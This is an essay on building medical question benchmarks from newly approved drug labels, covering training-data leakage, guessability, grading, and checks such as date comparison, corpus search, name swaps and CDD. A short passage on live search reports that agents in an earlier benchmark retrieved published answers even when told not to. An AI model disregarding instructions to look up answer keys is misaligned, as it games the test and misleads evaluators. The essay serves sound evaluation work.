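No section of the label is safe as a whole, but most contain something that is hard to guess. The drugs in the right-hand column are 2024 approvals from the worked examples in *TxAgent*:

| Section | Easy to guess | Harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2, dosage | Do older patients need a lower dose? | What is the highest dose of Cobenfy for older patients? (100 mg/20 mg twice daily) |
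| 4, contraindications | Can patients with a serious allergy to the drug take it? | Which enzyme must a medicine not depend on if the patient takes Xolremdi? (CYP2D6) |
| 8, specific populations | Does the label cover use in children? | From what age can children take Duvyzat? (6 years) |

Storage and patient counseling are mostly poor sources of questions. Room temperature is a good guess for nearly any tablet, and patients should nearly always tell their doctor if they are pregnant. Dose changes for kidney or liver disease, monitoring schedules and instructions for a missed dose are more promising because they vary from drug to drug.

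Exact numbers are hard to guess, but trial reports often contain them, so asking for them can reduce guessing but increase fact leakage. It can also turn the benchmark into a test of trivia. Xiong and colleagues asked FDA reviewers which questions were worth keeping. Their examples include a rejected question on whether the painkiller Zorvolex causes cancer in mice and a retained one on how food changes its absorption. The second is more useful, but absorption can only go up, go down or stay the same. Asking for the approximate size of the change would make the question much harder to guess.

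Good wrong options can often come from the label. Younger adults can take up to 125 mg/30 mg of Cobenfy twice daily, so that dose is a natural wrong option in the question about older patients. The trial's dose or the dose of a similar drug also works as a wrong option. The right number should not always be in the middle of the range, since a model could learn to pick the middle.

### Free-text answers

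Removing all the answer options brings g close to zero when the answer is a dose or an enzyme. It lowers g little for yes-or-no questions or standard warnings, which a model can guess just as well without options.

Free-text answers also need a grader. For FDARxBench, GPT-5.1 compared each answer with a reference answer. A correct answer could paraphrase the reference, but it had to include all the clinically important information and the same key numbers, without adding unsupported clinical facts. In a check of 19 single-section answers, the grader passed only 8 of the 12 that people judged correct, and none that they judged wrong. The average closed-book score of 22% may therefore be somewhat too low.

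Closed-book accuracy can also be low because a model declines to answer. The prompt told models not to invent facts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.2%, probably because it usually declined. The grader put these answers in a separate category, but they still count against accuracy. On DrugPC, an equally uncertain model had to choose an option and would be right at least a quarter of the time. To detect leakage, a benchmark builder should tell models to give their best guess, and should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

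### When the question writer takes the test

GPT-4 wrote the pharmacology questions for ClinicBench and scored highest on them, but there is little sign that writing them helped. It led Llama 3 70B by only 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 to 5.9 points on four sets of exam-style medical questions it had not written.

FDARxBench gives more reason for concern. GPT-4o-mini wrote and filtered its questions. On two-section questions with the right passages supplied, this small and fairly old model had the highest score, 82.2%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and nine points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. It had no such lead when the models had to use the whole label. GPT-4o-mini's wording was also closer to the reference answers than GPT-5.1's was. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the grader, GPT-5.1, can mark down an answer for being more complete than the reference, which would favor a model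 that writes similarly short answers. GPT-5.1 also graded its own answers.

Neither the question writer nor the grader should be one of the models being compared, and both should preferably come from developers with no model in the comparison. If no such model is available to write the questions, two of the tested models can each write half. Suppose the first model leads by 5 points on its own half and trails by 1 point on the other. If the halves are otherwise alike, the first model is really about 2 points better, and writing the questions gives a model an advantage of about 3 points.

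## Testing for leakage that remains

Once the questions are written, benchmark builders can test models for signs that the answers were in their training data. One check compares scores on older and newer material. Others search the training data, swap drug names or measure how familiar a text is to a model. No check catches every kind of leakage, and a clean result from each supports a different claim.

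### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If leakage raises a model's scores, the model should score lower on material published after its training cutoff. Anyone who can query the model can check this, as long as the developer has published the cutoff.

For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases that people had discussed with doctors on four online medical forums since January 2023. A language model turned the doctors' advice into grading criteria, and 38 models answered the cases. The abstract reports that 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training cutoffs, "confirming pervasive data contamination risks".

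That 84% (32 of 38 models) is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yan and colleagues compared each model's post-cutoff score with its score on the full set, which shrinks the gap because the full set includes the post-cutoff cases. If a third of the cases are newer than the cutoff, a 3-point gap measured this way means a 4.5-point gap between older and newer cases. Even so, the largest drop was only 3.99%. The 32 drops are also not independent, because the models' post-cutoff cases overlap. If the cases from late 2025 happened to be harder, most models would do worse on them.

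Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026 alone, first closed-book and then with retrieved medical texts:

| Model | Cutoff or release date listed | Full set | January 2026, closed-book | January 2026, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | June 2024 | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2024 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | May 2025 | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |
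| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Baichuan-M3 | January 2026 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |

All six models did worse on the new cases. If leakage were the main reason, the scores of models with later dates should fall more, since more of the full set would predate them. The table shows no clear sign of this, and Baichuan-M3, which has the latest date, had the smallest drop. Retrieval raised every score, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that the models lacked knowledge. But they did not try retrieval on the older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

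In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap using questions based on published case reports. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of the older cases, but its success rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its cutoff. The researchers attribute such gaps to both leakage and outdated knowledge, without separating the two. Newer cases could also be harder, because journals tend to publish a case report when it adds something to earlier ones.

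### Separating leakage from difficulty

Comparing two models on the same questions gets around much of this problem. Suppose model A has a cutoff at the end of September 2023 and model B at the end of September 2025. A builder uses one procedure to write questions about roughly 50 drugs from each of three years. The scores in this example are invented:

| Drugs approved in | Whose training data could include the labels? | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
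|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Both | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| 2024 | Model B's only | 52% | 66% | 14 points |
| 2026 | Neither | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Model A scores 18 points lower on the 2024 drugs than on the 2021 drugs. Harder questions may explain some of this drop, but they should lower model B's score by about as much, and B scores only 8 points lower. B's lead over A is therefore 10 points larger on the 2024 drugs, whose labels could be in B's training data but not in A's. Those 10 points are the estimate of how much leakage raised B's score.

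The 2026 drugs test the assumption behind the estimate. If model B were better at guessing about unfamiliar drugs, it would have a large lead on the 2026 drugs as well. Its lead on them is 5 points, close to its 4-point lead on the oldest drugs, so the assumption looks reasonable.

The comparison needs many drugs. Suppose B's lead varies from drug to drug with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 drugs a year, the margin of error on the 10-point estimate is 1.96 × √(20²/50 + 20²/50), or about 8 points. With 25 drugs a year, it would be about 11 points, so the whole effect could be due to chance.

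This method detects only what entered the training data between the two cutoffs. If a company published a drug's trial results in 2022, both models could have learned them, and this fact leakage would cancel out along with the difficulty. To look for such leakage, a builder can compare questions about the same drugs, setting those whose answers were public before the cutoff against those whose answers the search did not find, after correcting both groups for guessing.

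Equal scores on old and new drugs do not by themselves rule out leakage. If model A did no better on the 2021 drugs than on the 2026 drugs, having the labels in its training data would have made no difference to its score. The questions might be too easy to guess, or the model might not have retained the labels, and in either case the test could not have detected leakage.

### Searching the training data

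The most direct check is to look for the drug in the training data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this in *When helpfulness backfires*, a study of models' tendency to go along with a user's mistaken request (sycophancy). They asked models to write letters warning people off a brand-name drug and recommending its generic equivalent, which is the same drug. To include both common and rare drugs, they used the search tool Infini-gram to count generic names in four open text collections (Dolma, C4, RedPajama and the Pile), ranked the names by frequency, and picked 50 drugs from five bands, from the top ten down to about rank 400.

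The models in that study came from OpenAI and Meta, which do not publish their training data, so the counts were only a proxy for what that data contained. The proxy is reasonable for old drugs but fails for new ones. The Pile dates from 2020 and C4 from 2019, so a drug approved in 2025 will be almost absent from both, even if it appears often in the training data of a 2026 model.

A search for leaked text is conclusive only when it is run on the model's own training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) identify OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as the open models that provide the data from all three stages of their training. They indexed the full OLMo 2 data to find passages that the models had not seen, and accepted a passage as unseen if fewer than 20% of its 13-token runs occurred anywhere in the data. An earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%.

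A builder should not apply that rule to a drug label without reading the matches. Labels share so much standard wording that a new one could exceed 20% even if the training data never mentioned the drug. A better check is to search for the drug's names, including the company code, and then look for the answer in the documents that mention them. For Kisunla's dosage, that means finding every document with "donanemab" or "LY3002813" and checking it for 1,400 mg, with and without the comma. This search still misses a patent that shows the molecule without naming it.

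Name counts can also be misleading. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that brand names occurred an average of 234,138 times each in Dolma, but the median was 698. A few very common names must account for most of the total, and some of them may have other meanings, even though Gallifant and colleagues had already removed brand names such as "today" and "perform" for that reason.

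A benchmark builder who mainly wants to test commercial models can still benefit from including an open one. If the open model chooses correctly when its training data contains no trace of the answer, it must have guessed or inferred the answer, which gives a check on the guessing rate. This does not show what a commercial model was trained on, since commercial developers may use other data.

### Swapping brand and generic names

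Gallifant and colleagues built a dataset called RABBITS to test whether a drug's name affects a model's answers. They started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US government drug vocabulary, and reduced them to 525 pairs. They swapped the paired names in questions from two medical exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, such as one where the brand name belonged to a skin cream but the patient was receiving the drug by infusion. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Nearly all the swaps replaced a generic name with a brand name, because the original questions rarely used brand names.

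Of 23 models, 21 did worse with brand names, and the average drop was about 4 points. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy, so not knowing the names can't explain much of the drop. Some of the commercial models' scores are hard to believe, though. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 97.3% on the original questions, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

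Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the original questions. They searched Dolma for eight-word sequences from each benchmark and found overlap for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. But the models' scores fell more on MedMCQA. If memorized wording made the models fragile, the larger drop would more likely be on MedQA. A simpler explanation may be that MedMCQA's questions are mostly short, so the drug name makes up more of the text.

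They also tested a version of OLMo trained only on Dolma. Its score fell by 3 points on MedMCQA and did not fall on MedQA, but its original MedQA score was 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so that score could not have fallen much.

The results for fine-tuned models are more convincing. Two medical versions of Llama 3 8B scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the base model. When the questions used brand names, the medical versions lost 14 and 15 points, about twice as much as the base model. Part of their gain from fine-tuning apparently depended on the wording of the tests.

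With a new drug, a higher score under the generic name, such as GPT-4o's on GenericPC, may come from trial reports or from the name's ending. The invented names used to measure guessing can also separate these two explanations. Swapping the names cannot detect a fact the model has learned under both.

If a model can give the generic name for a brand that appeared after its stated training cutoff, it has probably trained on later text, since brand names are close to arbitrary. DrugPC already contains questions that match brand and generic names, and scores on them would be worth reporting separately. These questions should be free-text, because a model could answer multiple-choice versions by elimination.

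### Measuring familiarity with a passage

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than new text, and many detection methods rely on this. One averages the probabilities over the whole passage. Another, Min-k% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a passage with no very unlikely tokens is probably one the model has seen. A third, Zlib, adjusts for how much a compression program can shrink the text, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data just because it is predictable.

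Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, using its training data to identify which passages the models had been trained on. They matched these passages with others outside the training data for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that they ranked a passage from the training data above one from outside it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Zlib was one of the best methods, but its AUC was only 0.59 on passages from pre-training, the stage when a model would normally be trained on a drug label.

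These methods often looked better in earlier tests, partly because many of those tests used old web pages as the seen text and new ones as the unseen text. A method could then do well by detecting differences between old and new writing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges this weakness but uses such tests anyway, because few others work for OpenAI's closed models. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the passages, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

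A builder who compares labels from before and after a cutoff has the same problem, since the two groups differ in age by design. One safeguard, used by Shi and colleagues, is to train a simple word-count classifier to tell the groups apart without using the language model. Theirs did no better than chance on their matched passages. If such a classifier can separate the old labels from the new ones, a familiarity score that also separates them is not evidence about the training data.

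Repeated wording causes another problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may share much of its wording with texts inside it, while a paraphrase of a training text may match nothing in the training data. Drug labels are an extreme case. A model could predict most of a new label's wording from the labels of older drugs in the same class and still be unable to give the new drug's dose.

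Testing single facts therefore makes more sense than testing whole passages. A builder could take the sentence that gives the dose, write several copies with other plausible doses, and check whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true version. The rest of the wording, and its age, are then the same in every copy. This test requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and a model could still guess the true dose without having seen it in training.

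### Contamination rates in MedThink-Bench

One method, Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), needs only the model's answers. The tester asks the model the same question many times with some randomness in the output, and once without. If the random answers are almost identical to the non-random one, the model may be reproducing a memorized answer.

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied CDD to MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public medical datasets. They generated 50 random answers per question and counted an answer as a match if it differed from the fixed answer by no more than 5% of its length. They flagged a question if more than 1% of the answers matched, so a single match was enough.

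MedGemma-27B had the highest rate of flagged questions, 25.2%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 11.8%. The rate was 0.4% for GPT-4o and zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. The test could not be run on OpenAI's o3 because users can't adjust the model's randomness.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues also tested the models on 200 questions with no sign of contamination. The models' reasoning scores hardly changed, but MedGemma-27B and Llama 3.3 70B gave noticeably fewer correct final answers. Leakage could explain this drop, but so could how the questions were chosen. A model may repeat itself because a question is easy, and removing easy questions lowers its score even if nothing leaked. The zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B is another reason for caution. Its developers built it on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model with 11.8%. Their extra training can't have changed what the original model was trained on, but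 it may well have made the answers more varied.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on models with known contamination: three small models fine-tuned on math and programming benchmarks, with some test questions included 1, 5 or 10 times. CDD worked only after a model had memorized answers word for word. For the largest model, it was clearly better than chance in only 7 of 27 conditions, while a method based on average token probability succeeded in 26. When the training data included each test question only once, CDD's accuracy was between 50% and 53%, where 50% is chance.

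Sela's models had at most 410 million parameters, and earlier work had found CDD useful at 7 billion, so CDD may fail less badly on the models in MedThink-Bench. Still, a low CDD rate mainly rules out recitation. A model that has learned a drug's dose from a trial report can state it in 50 different ways, and CDD would miss it.

Different methods can give very different results. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested two methods on the same 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. A web search found substantial overlap and the correct answer for 13.8% of the questions. The other method, which asked six models to restore a missing word or a hidden wrong option, flagged an average of 72.5%. The second figure is probably much too high, because a fluent model can often fill in a missing word from context. A contamination rate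 therefore means little unless the paper also names the method and its threshold.

### Rewriting old questions

If an existing benchmark has leaked, rewording its questions is easier than finding new sources. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 other MMLU questions so that they described key terms indirectly, and average accuracy fell by 7 points. But a drop like this could occur because rewording removed the effect of leakage or just because it made the questions harder.

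Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They took ten models that appeared not to have trained on five benchmarks, then deliberately fine-tuned them on the test questions. They evaluated 20 ways of rewriting the questions using two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
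- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals.

No method improved resistance significantly on all five benchmarks compared with leaving the questions unchanged. Synonyms and typing errors kept fidelity high but hardly affected resistance. Combining six kinds of edit raised resistance on MMLU only from 0.882 to 0.901, and fidelity was 0.686, so nearly a third of the results changed for clean models. Writing new questions about the same topics gave higher resistance, up to 0.971, but fidelity was about 0.66.

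Low fidelity can mean that a question is broken. One original question was "At what age can you vote?" The rewritten version specified the United States, which made the original answer wrong. People would have to check such questions, which would remove much of the saving.

Sun and colleagues used three detection methods to confirm that the models were uncontaminated at the start, but such methods can miss a lot of leakage. This is not a concern for RepliQA, a recent benchmark about invented people and events, which the models can't have known about. Of the five benchmarks, it is also the most similar to a set of questions about new drugs. Translating RepliQA's questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966, probably because the models had memorized answers to the English wording without learning the facts more generally.

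Rewriting questions protects, at best, against item leakage. If a drug's label was in the training data, rewording a question doesn't change the answer the model may have learned from that label, so the altered questions in BioPulse-QA do not protect against source leakage. Preventing source leakage requires facts that were not in the model's training data.

### What a clean result allows a builder to claim

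| Check | Access needed | Claim that a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on the same old and new drugs | Queries to both models, and their cutoffs | Any gain from text published between the cutoffs is within the margin of error |
| Corpus search | The tested model's own training data | The data does not contain the names and phrases searched for |
| Name swap | Queries | The score does not depend on which name the question uses |
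| Familiarity with a passage | Token probabilities | The passage is no more familiar than the passages compared with it |
| CDD | Repeated answers with adjustable randomness | The model does not recite its answers |

Only the corpus search can come close to showing that an answer was absent from the training data, and it works for very few models. None of the checks justifies calling a benchmark "contamination-free", as the full title of *LiveMedBench* does. A builder can instead state the largest effect the test might have missed. In the invented example, a difference of 2 points with a margin of 8 would mean leakage could still have added up to 10 points.

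None of the new-drug benchmarks appears to have used these checks to look for leakage, although BrandPC and GenericPC in effect swap drug names. DrugPC mainly lacks a matching set of questions about older drugs. Its developers could produce one by running the same procedure on drugs approved in 2021, then test GPT-4o and a model with a 2025 cutoff on both sets. If DrugPC's questions had reached the newer model's training data, the result would also reflect item leakage.

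## Evaluating systems that can look up the label

Many medical AI systems now search the web or query a drug database before they answer. These systems can read the answer in a newly approved drug's label, so a high score on such drugs is not a sign of leakage. The score measures whether the system finds the right passage and understands it.

A recent approval date still helps, because it makes a correct answer better evidence that the search worked. A system that gives the correct dose of a drug from 1995 may have looked it up or remembered it. If the drug is newer than the model's training data, the model is much less likely to make up for a failed search from memory, though it could still guess the dose or know it from trial reports.

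### What TxAgent's scores compare

TxAgent writes down what information it needs, a small search model suggests tools, and TxAgent calls one or more of them and reads the results. It repeats these steps until it can answer. One example question was about the highest dose of Cobenfy for a 70-year-old with schizophrenia. TxAgent called one tool for the label's dosage text and another for the text on older patients, then combined the two.

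Many of TxAgent's tools fetch individual label sections from openFDA, which holds the labels that DrugPC's questions came from. TxAgent therefore rarely has to search a whole label for one sentence, which was much of the difficulty in FDARxBench.

With these tools, TxAgent scored 93.8% on the multiple-choice version of DrugPC and 92.1% on the open-ended version. It lost less than 2 points without the options, far less than the closed-book models did. This suggests that TxAgent usually did not need the options to find the answer.

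TxAgent's developers removed drugs approved after 2023 from its fine-tuning data, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the 2024 labels during fine-tuning. But they filtered by drug, so text about older ingredients, such as the cefepime in Exblifep, probably remained.

The best evidence that the tools help is that scores fell by 21 to 25 points when a language model replaced them, since only the source of the information had changed. But access to the FDA text is not enough by itself. The developers trained a version that called the same tools without writing out any reasoning, and it scored only 71.5%.

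TxAgent's 17-point lead over GPT-4o shows that a system with access to the drug label outperforms a model without it, but not that TxAgent reasons better. TxAgent was also trained on 85,340 questions from the same generator that produced DrugPC. *TxAgent* makes a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1 and concludes that specialized reasoning and tool use matter more than model size. DeepSeek-R1 had no tools, so the result supports the claim about tool use but not the claim about reasoning. A fair comparison would give every model the same tools or the same label text.

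### Tool users that never answer

The developers did give the full set of tools to two other systems, WattTool 8B and ToolACE 8B. Like TxAgent, both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. An answer counts as invalid if the system never produces a usable response. The accuracies of the two systems follow from the leads that *TxAgent* reports, and the last column divides accuracy by the share of valid answers:

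| System and format | Accuracy | Invalid answers | Accuracy on valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WattTool 8B, multiple-choice | 34.7% | 58.9% | 84% |
| WattTool 8B, open-ended | 37.1% | 56.6% | 85% |
| ToolACE 8B, multiple-choice | 31.3% | 63.1% | 85% |
| ToolACE 8B, open-ended | 32.7% | 60.7% | 83% |

Both systems had far lower accuracy with the labels than Llama 3.1 70B had without them. But in most of their failures they never gave an answer, often because they repeated the same tool call until they reached the step limit. When they did answer, they were right about 84% of the time, although they may have finished mainly the easier questions.

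TxAgent's lead of about 60 points over these systems therefore mostly reflects its training in using this kind of toolbox, and is weak evidence of how well each system reads a label. Readers can see this when a benchmark reports invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

### The label in the prompt

BioPulse-QA removes the search step by putting the source text in the prompt. On drug labels, OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall F1 score (0.92), scored 0.88 on questions that the label answers directly and 0.98 on those that need an inference. The inference questions may be easier because many of them ask for a yes or no, which is easy to guess and easy to grade. F1 also penalizes a correct answer to a direct question if its wording differs from the reference. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.85 on the inference questions.

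The date filter seems to have had little effect on these scores, and the kind of document seems to have mattered much more. BioPulse-QA applies the same filter to clinical trial records, where the best overall score was only 0.57. Models often replied "Not available" when the answer was in the text they were given, and such replies made up 83 of 91 incorrect results on trial records.

This date filter doesn't show that a model read the supplied text instead of relying on memory, although a date filter could in principle. It admits old drugs such as Iclusig, whose 45 mg starting dose a model could give from memory. Running the models without the supplied text would have shown how often this happens, but Bhattarai and colleagues report no such test.

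When the builder supplies the label, a simpler way to separate reading from memory is to change a fact in the text, for example from 45 mg to 35 mg, and adjust the answer key. This works for drugs of any age. A model that reads the text will answer 35 mg, and one that relies on memory will answer 45 mg. The altered labels must stay private because they contain false medical information. A recent approval date matters more when the system has to find the label itself, because the builder can't alter the copy on a public website.

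### CURE-Bench

CURE-Bench was a competition on drug decisions at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *CURE-Bench*, describes one track for models that rely on internal knowledge and one for systems that use tools. The competition website, CURE-Bench (2025), lists 12 tasks. Ten have the same or nearly the same names as question groups in DrugPC, and the other two are treatment recommendation and adverse events. Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025) counts 1,622 entrants, 398 teams and 3,383 submissions.

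The organizers produced the questions with an extended version of TxAgent's question generator. They apparently did not consider how recently drugs were approved, since neither the abstract nor the website mentions a rule about approval dates. The closed-book track therefore measures knowledge of drugs in general, and a high score on it is not evidence of leakage.

Participants received 459 validation questions with answers and two test sets, of 2,097 and 2,491 questions, without answers. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, ran three Gemini models on the second test set with and without web search:

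| Model | Without search | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 69.6% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 74.8% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 71.0% | 81.3% | 10.3 |

Each row compares a model with itself, which makes the gains easier to interpret than TxAgent's lead over GPT-4o. The gains are also much smaller than the 21 to 25 points that real tools added on DrugPC. One likely reason is that many of the drugs were already in the models' training data. General web search may also be worse than openFDA at finding the right section of a label.

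TxAgent itself scored 69.3% on this test set, although Xie and Zhang report that it scored 92.0% on the validation questions. They suggest that the test cases were more complex. Alternatively, some validation questions may have resembled TxAgent's training questions, since closely related generators produced both. This is only a guess, but they could easily have ruled it out by restricting the questions to drugs approved after 2023, which TxAgent's training data excluded.

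Xie and Zhang also examined 73 validation questions that TxAgent got wrong, and better search would have fixed only a minority of these errors. They classified 65.8% as failures of reasoning or retrieval, but in most of these TxAgent had retrieved enough evidence and didn't use it. In another 31.5%, TxAgent failed to produce an answer in the required form.

In *MedAI*, Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025) improved TxAgent by adding a tool that retrieves labels from DailyMed. This version was the most accurate retrieval setup they compared on the validation questions. They attribute the gain partly to up-to-date labels, but openFDA and DailyMed both draw on the labels that companies submit, so newer facts probably explain little of it. Their other explanation is more convincing: the DailyMed tool returns the full label in one call, whereas the openFDA tools return small pieces, so a broad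 question takes several calls, any of which can fail.

Another experiment by Cofala and colleagues comes close to the fair comparison that *TxAgent* lacks. They saved the text TxAgent retrieved in one run and gave it to several open models. All the models generally did better with the text than without it, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did better than TxAgent. When every model reads the same text, differences in searching no longer affect the scores, which then depend mostly on reading skill, along with what each model already knew.

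### How live search can find the answer key

A system with web access can find the benchmark as well as the label. If it pastes a question into a search engine, the top result may be the file of questions and answers that the builders uploaded, or a paper that prints the question as an example. The system can then copy the answer without reading the label. This item leakage happens during the test, so a training cutoff can't prevent it.

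Telling a system not to look up the label is not enough to stop it. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SciConBench, in which agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". It also cites Anthropic's report on how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in a web-browsing test.

Keeping the questions private, as CURE-Bench did with its test answers, prevents most of this. But every web search sends all or part of the question to an outside company that may store it. A benchmark builder who wants to reuse private questions should therefore let the system search only a local copy of the labels.

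### Restricted retrieval in BioStudyBench

BioStudyBench restricts search without removing it. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026, after the latest stated cutoff of the eight models tested. An agent receives the research question, finds and downloads public data, and tries to reach the study's published finding. For a numerical finding, it passes if its main estimate falls within the study's 95% confidence interval.

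Li and colleagues disabled web search and let the agents reach only approved data sites. Agents could still search the scientific literature through tools with several safeguards:

- The tools request only records from before the cutoff, then check the date of each result again. Some databases list a study as published on January 1 when they know only the year.
- They block the original paper under all its identifiers and web addresses.
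- They remove links to later papers that cite a result.
- After each run, an audit looks up every paper the agent encountered or cited from memory and flags any from after the cutoff.

In 17,429 calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. The filter therefore worked, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that some records may still have contained the answer.

A drug benchmark must adapt the date rule, because the system is supposed to find a label newer than the model's training data. The search tools should return only documents published up to a cutoff date that falls after the label's release but before the benchmark's. They must also block the benchmark's own pages, in case some have the wrong date.

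Li and colleagues also ran every task twice under different conditions: once with data and tools, and once with only the question. They repeated each version three times. Four of the eight models show the range:

| Model | Question only | With data and tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.7 |
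| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

The average gain was 47 points. Only the paired runs revealed that GPT-6 Astra could pass half the tasks with no data, even though every study was newer than its training data.

Guessing probably explains most of that. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the questions from 2,131 new papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still predicted the direction and significance correctly 83% of the time when a study had found an effect, but it was right only 16% of the time when a study had found none, because it usually predicted an effect. Li and colleagues used these predictions to remove guessable questions before choosing the 25 tasks, but the models still passed 24% to 51% of those tasks without data.

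### Questions the supplied text cannot answer

A system that relies on the label should also notice when the label does not contain the answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confident but unsupported* with questions about liver injury from 47 drugs, 25 of which were recent or little known. Five models rated each drug's risk three times closed-book and three times with a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The packets contained no drug labels.

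For 38 of the drugs, the packet had no direct evidence on liver injury. The prompt told models not to give a risk rating in such cases, and none of the five ever did. When tested closed-book, the same models declined to answer for only 5% to 33% of these drugs, depending on the model. For the recent or little-known drugs, they declined 8% to 49% of the time closed-book and 92% to 100% of the time with the packet.

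The contrast mainly shows that models follow an explicit rule. Shi, Ma and colleagues also describe it that way, because the prompt stated how many direct records the packet held. It does not show that a model would notice the gap without being told. The closed-book result is more useful to benchmark builders. Models readily give risk ratings for drugs they may know little about, so a confident answer is not evidence that a drug was in the training data.

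The models differed more when the packet did contain direct evidence. None refused to answer, but the share of answers that gave a risk level of low, moderate or high ranged from 26% for Qwen3.6-35B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8. A test that rewarded only caution would not have shown this difference.

The packets were also incomplete. A later search of PubMed titles and abstracts found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the packets had covered only nine of 14. "No evidence" in a test like this therefore means none in the supplied text. A drug label makes this easier to handle because it is a single document that a person can check in full. The original Kisunla label, for example, has no section on drug interactions. A builder could ask for the label's information on drug interactions and accept only the answer that it has no such section.

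### Three runs to report

A benchmark for systems that look up labels needs at least three runs on the same questions, with the same model version, answer format and grader:

| Run | What the system receives | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question | Leakage, guessability and general medical knowledge |
| Label supplied | The question and the saved label | Reading, plus everything in the closed-book score |
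| Retrieval with a log | The question and the search tools | Searching and reading, plus everything in the closed-book score |

The gain from the closed-book run to the supplied-label run shows how much having the label helps, and the gap between the supplied-label run and the retrieval run shows how much the system loses by having to search for it. In the retrieval run, the tools should search saved copies of the labels, because openFDA returns the current version, which may no longer match the answer key.

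The log should record every query, every document returned and the exact text that the model received. The builder can then check whether the system reached the benchmark's own pages and whether the text contained the answer. Suppose a system answers 405 of 500 questions correctly, or 81%. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Did the retrieved text contain the answer? | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
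| Yes | 345 | 50 |
| No | 60 | 45 |

The system answered 60 questions correctly without finding the relevant text, so those answers came from memory or guessing. It had retrieved the answer for 50 of the 95 questions it got wrong, so better search would not have fixed those errors.

The closed-book run also shows how many of the 345 answers needed the label. If the model got 207 of those questions right closed-book, only 138 correct answers depended on looking up the label. That is 28% of the test, far below the headline score of 81%. Questions that are harder to guess would raise this share, so they are useful in an open-book test too.

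## Reporting the design and replacing aged questions

To judge a claim about leakage, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the date comparison and to see how much of a score could come from guessing. The papers on ClinicBench, DrugPC and BioPulse-QA all leave out some of this detail. Even a well-documented benchmark ages, because newer models have later training cutoffs.

### What a paper should state

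A paper that relies on new drugs to limit leakage should give:

- every drug, with its first FDA approval date and the version of the label behind the questions
- the date field that decided which drugs counted as new
- each model's exact version and stated cutoff, and where the developer published that cutoff
- the dates of the tests
- whether the model had the label, search or other tools
- who wrote, reviewed and graded the questions
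- closed-book scores and a measured guessing rate for the same questions
- the leakage checks, and the largest effect they could have missed
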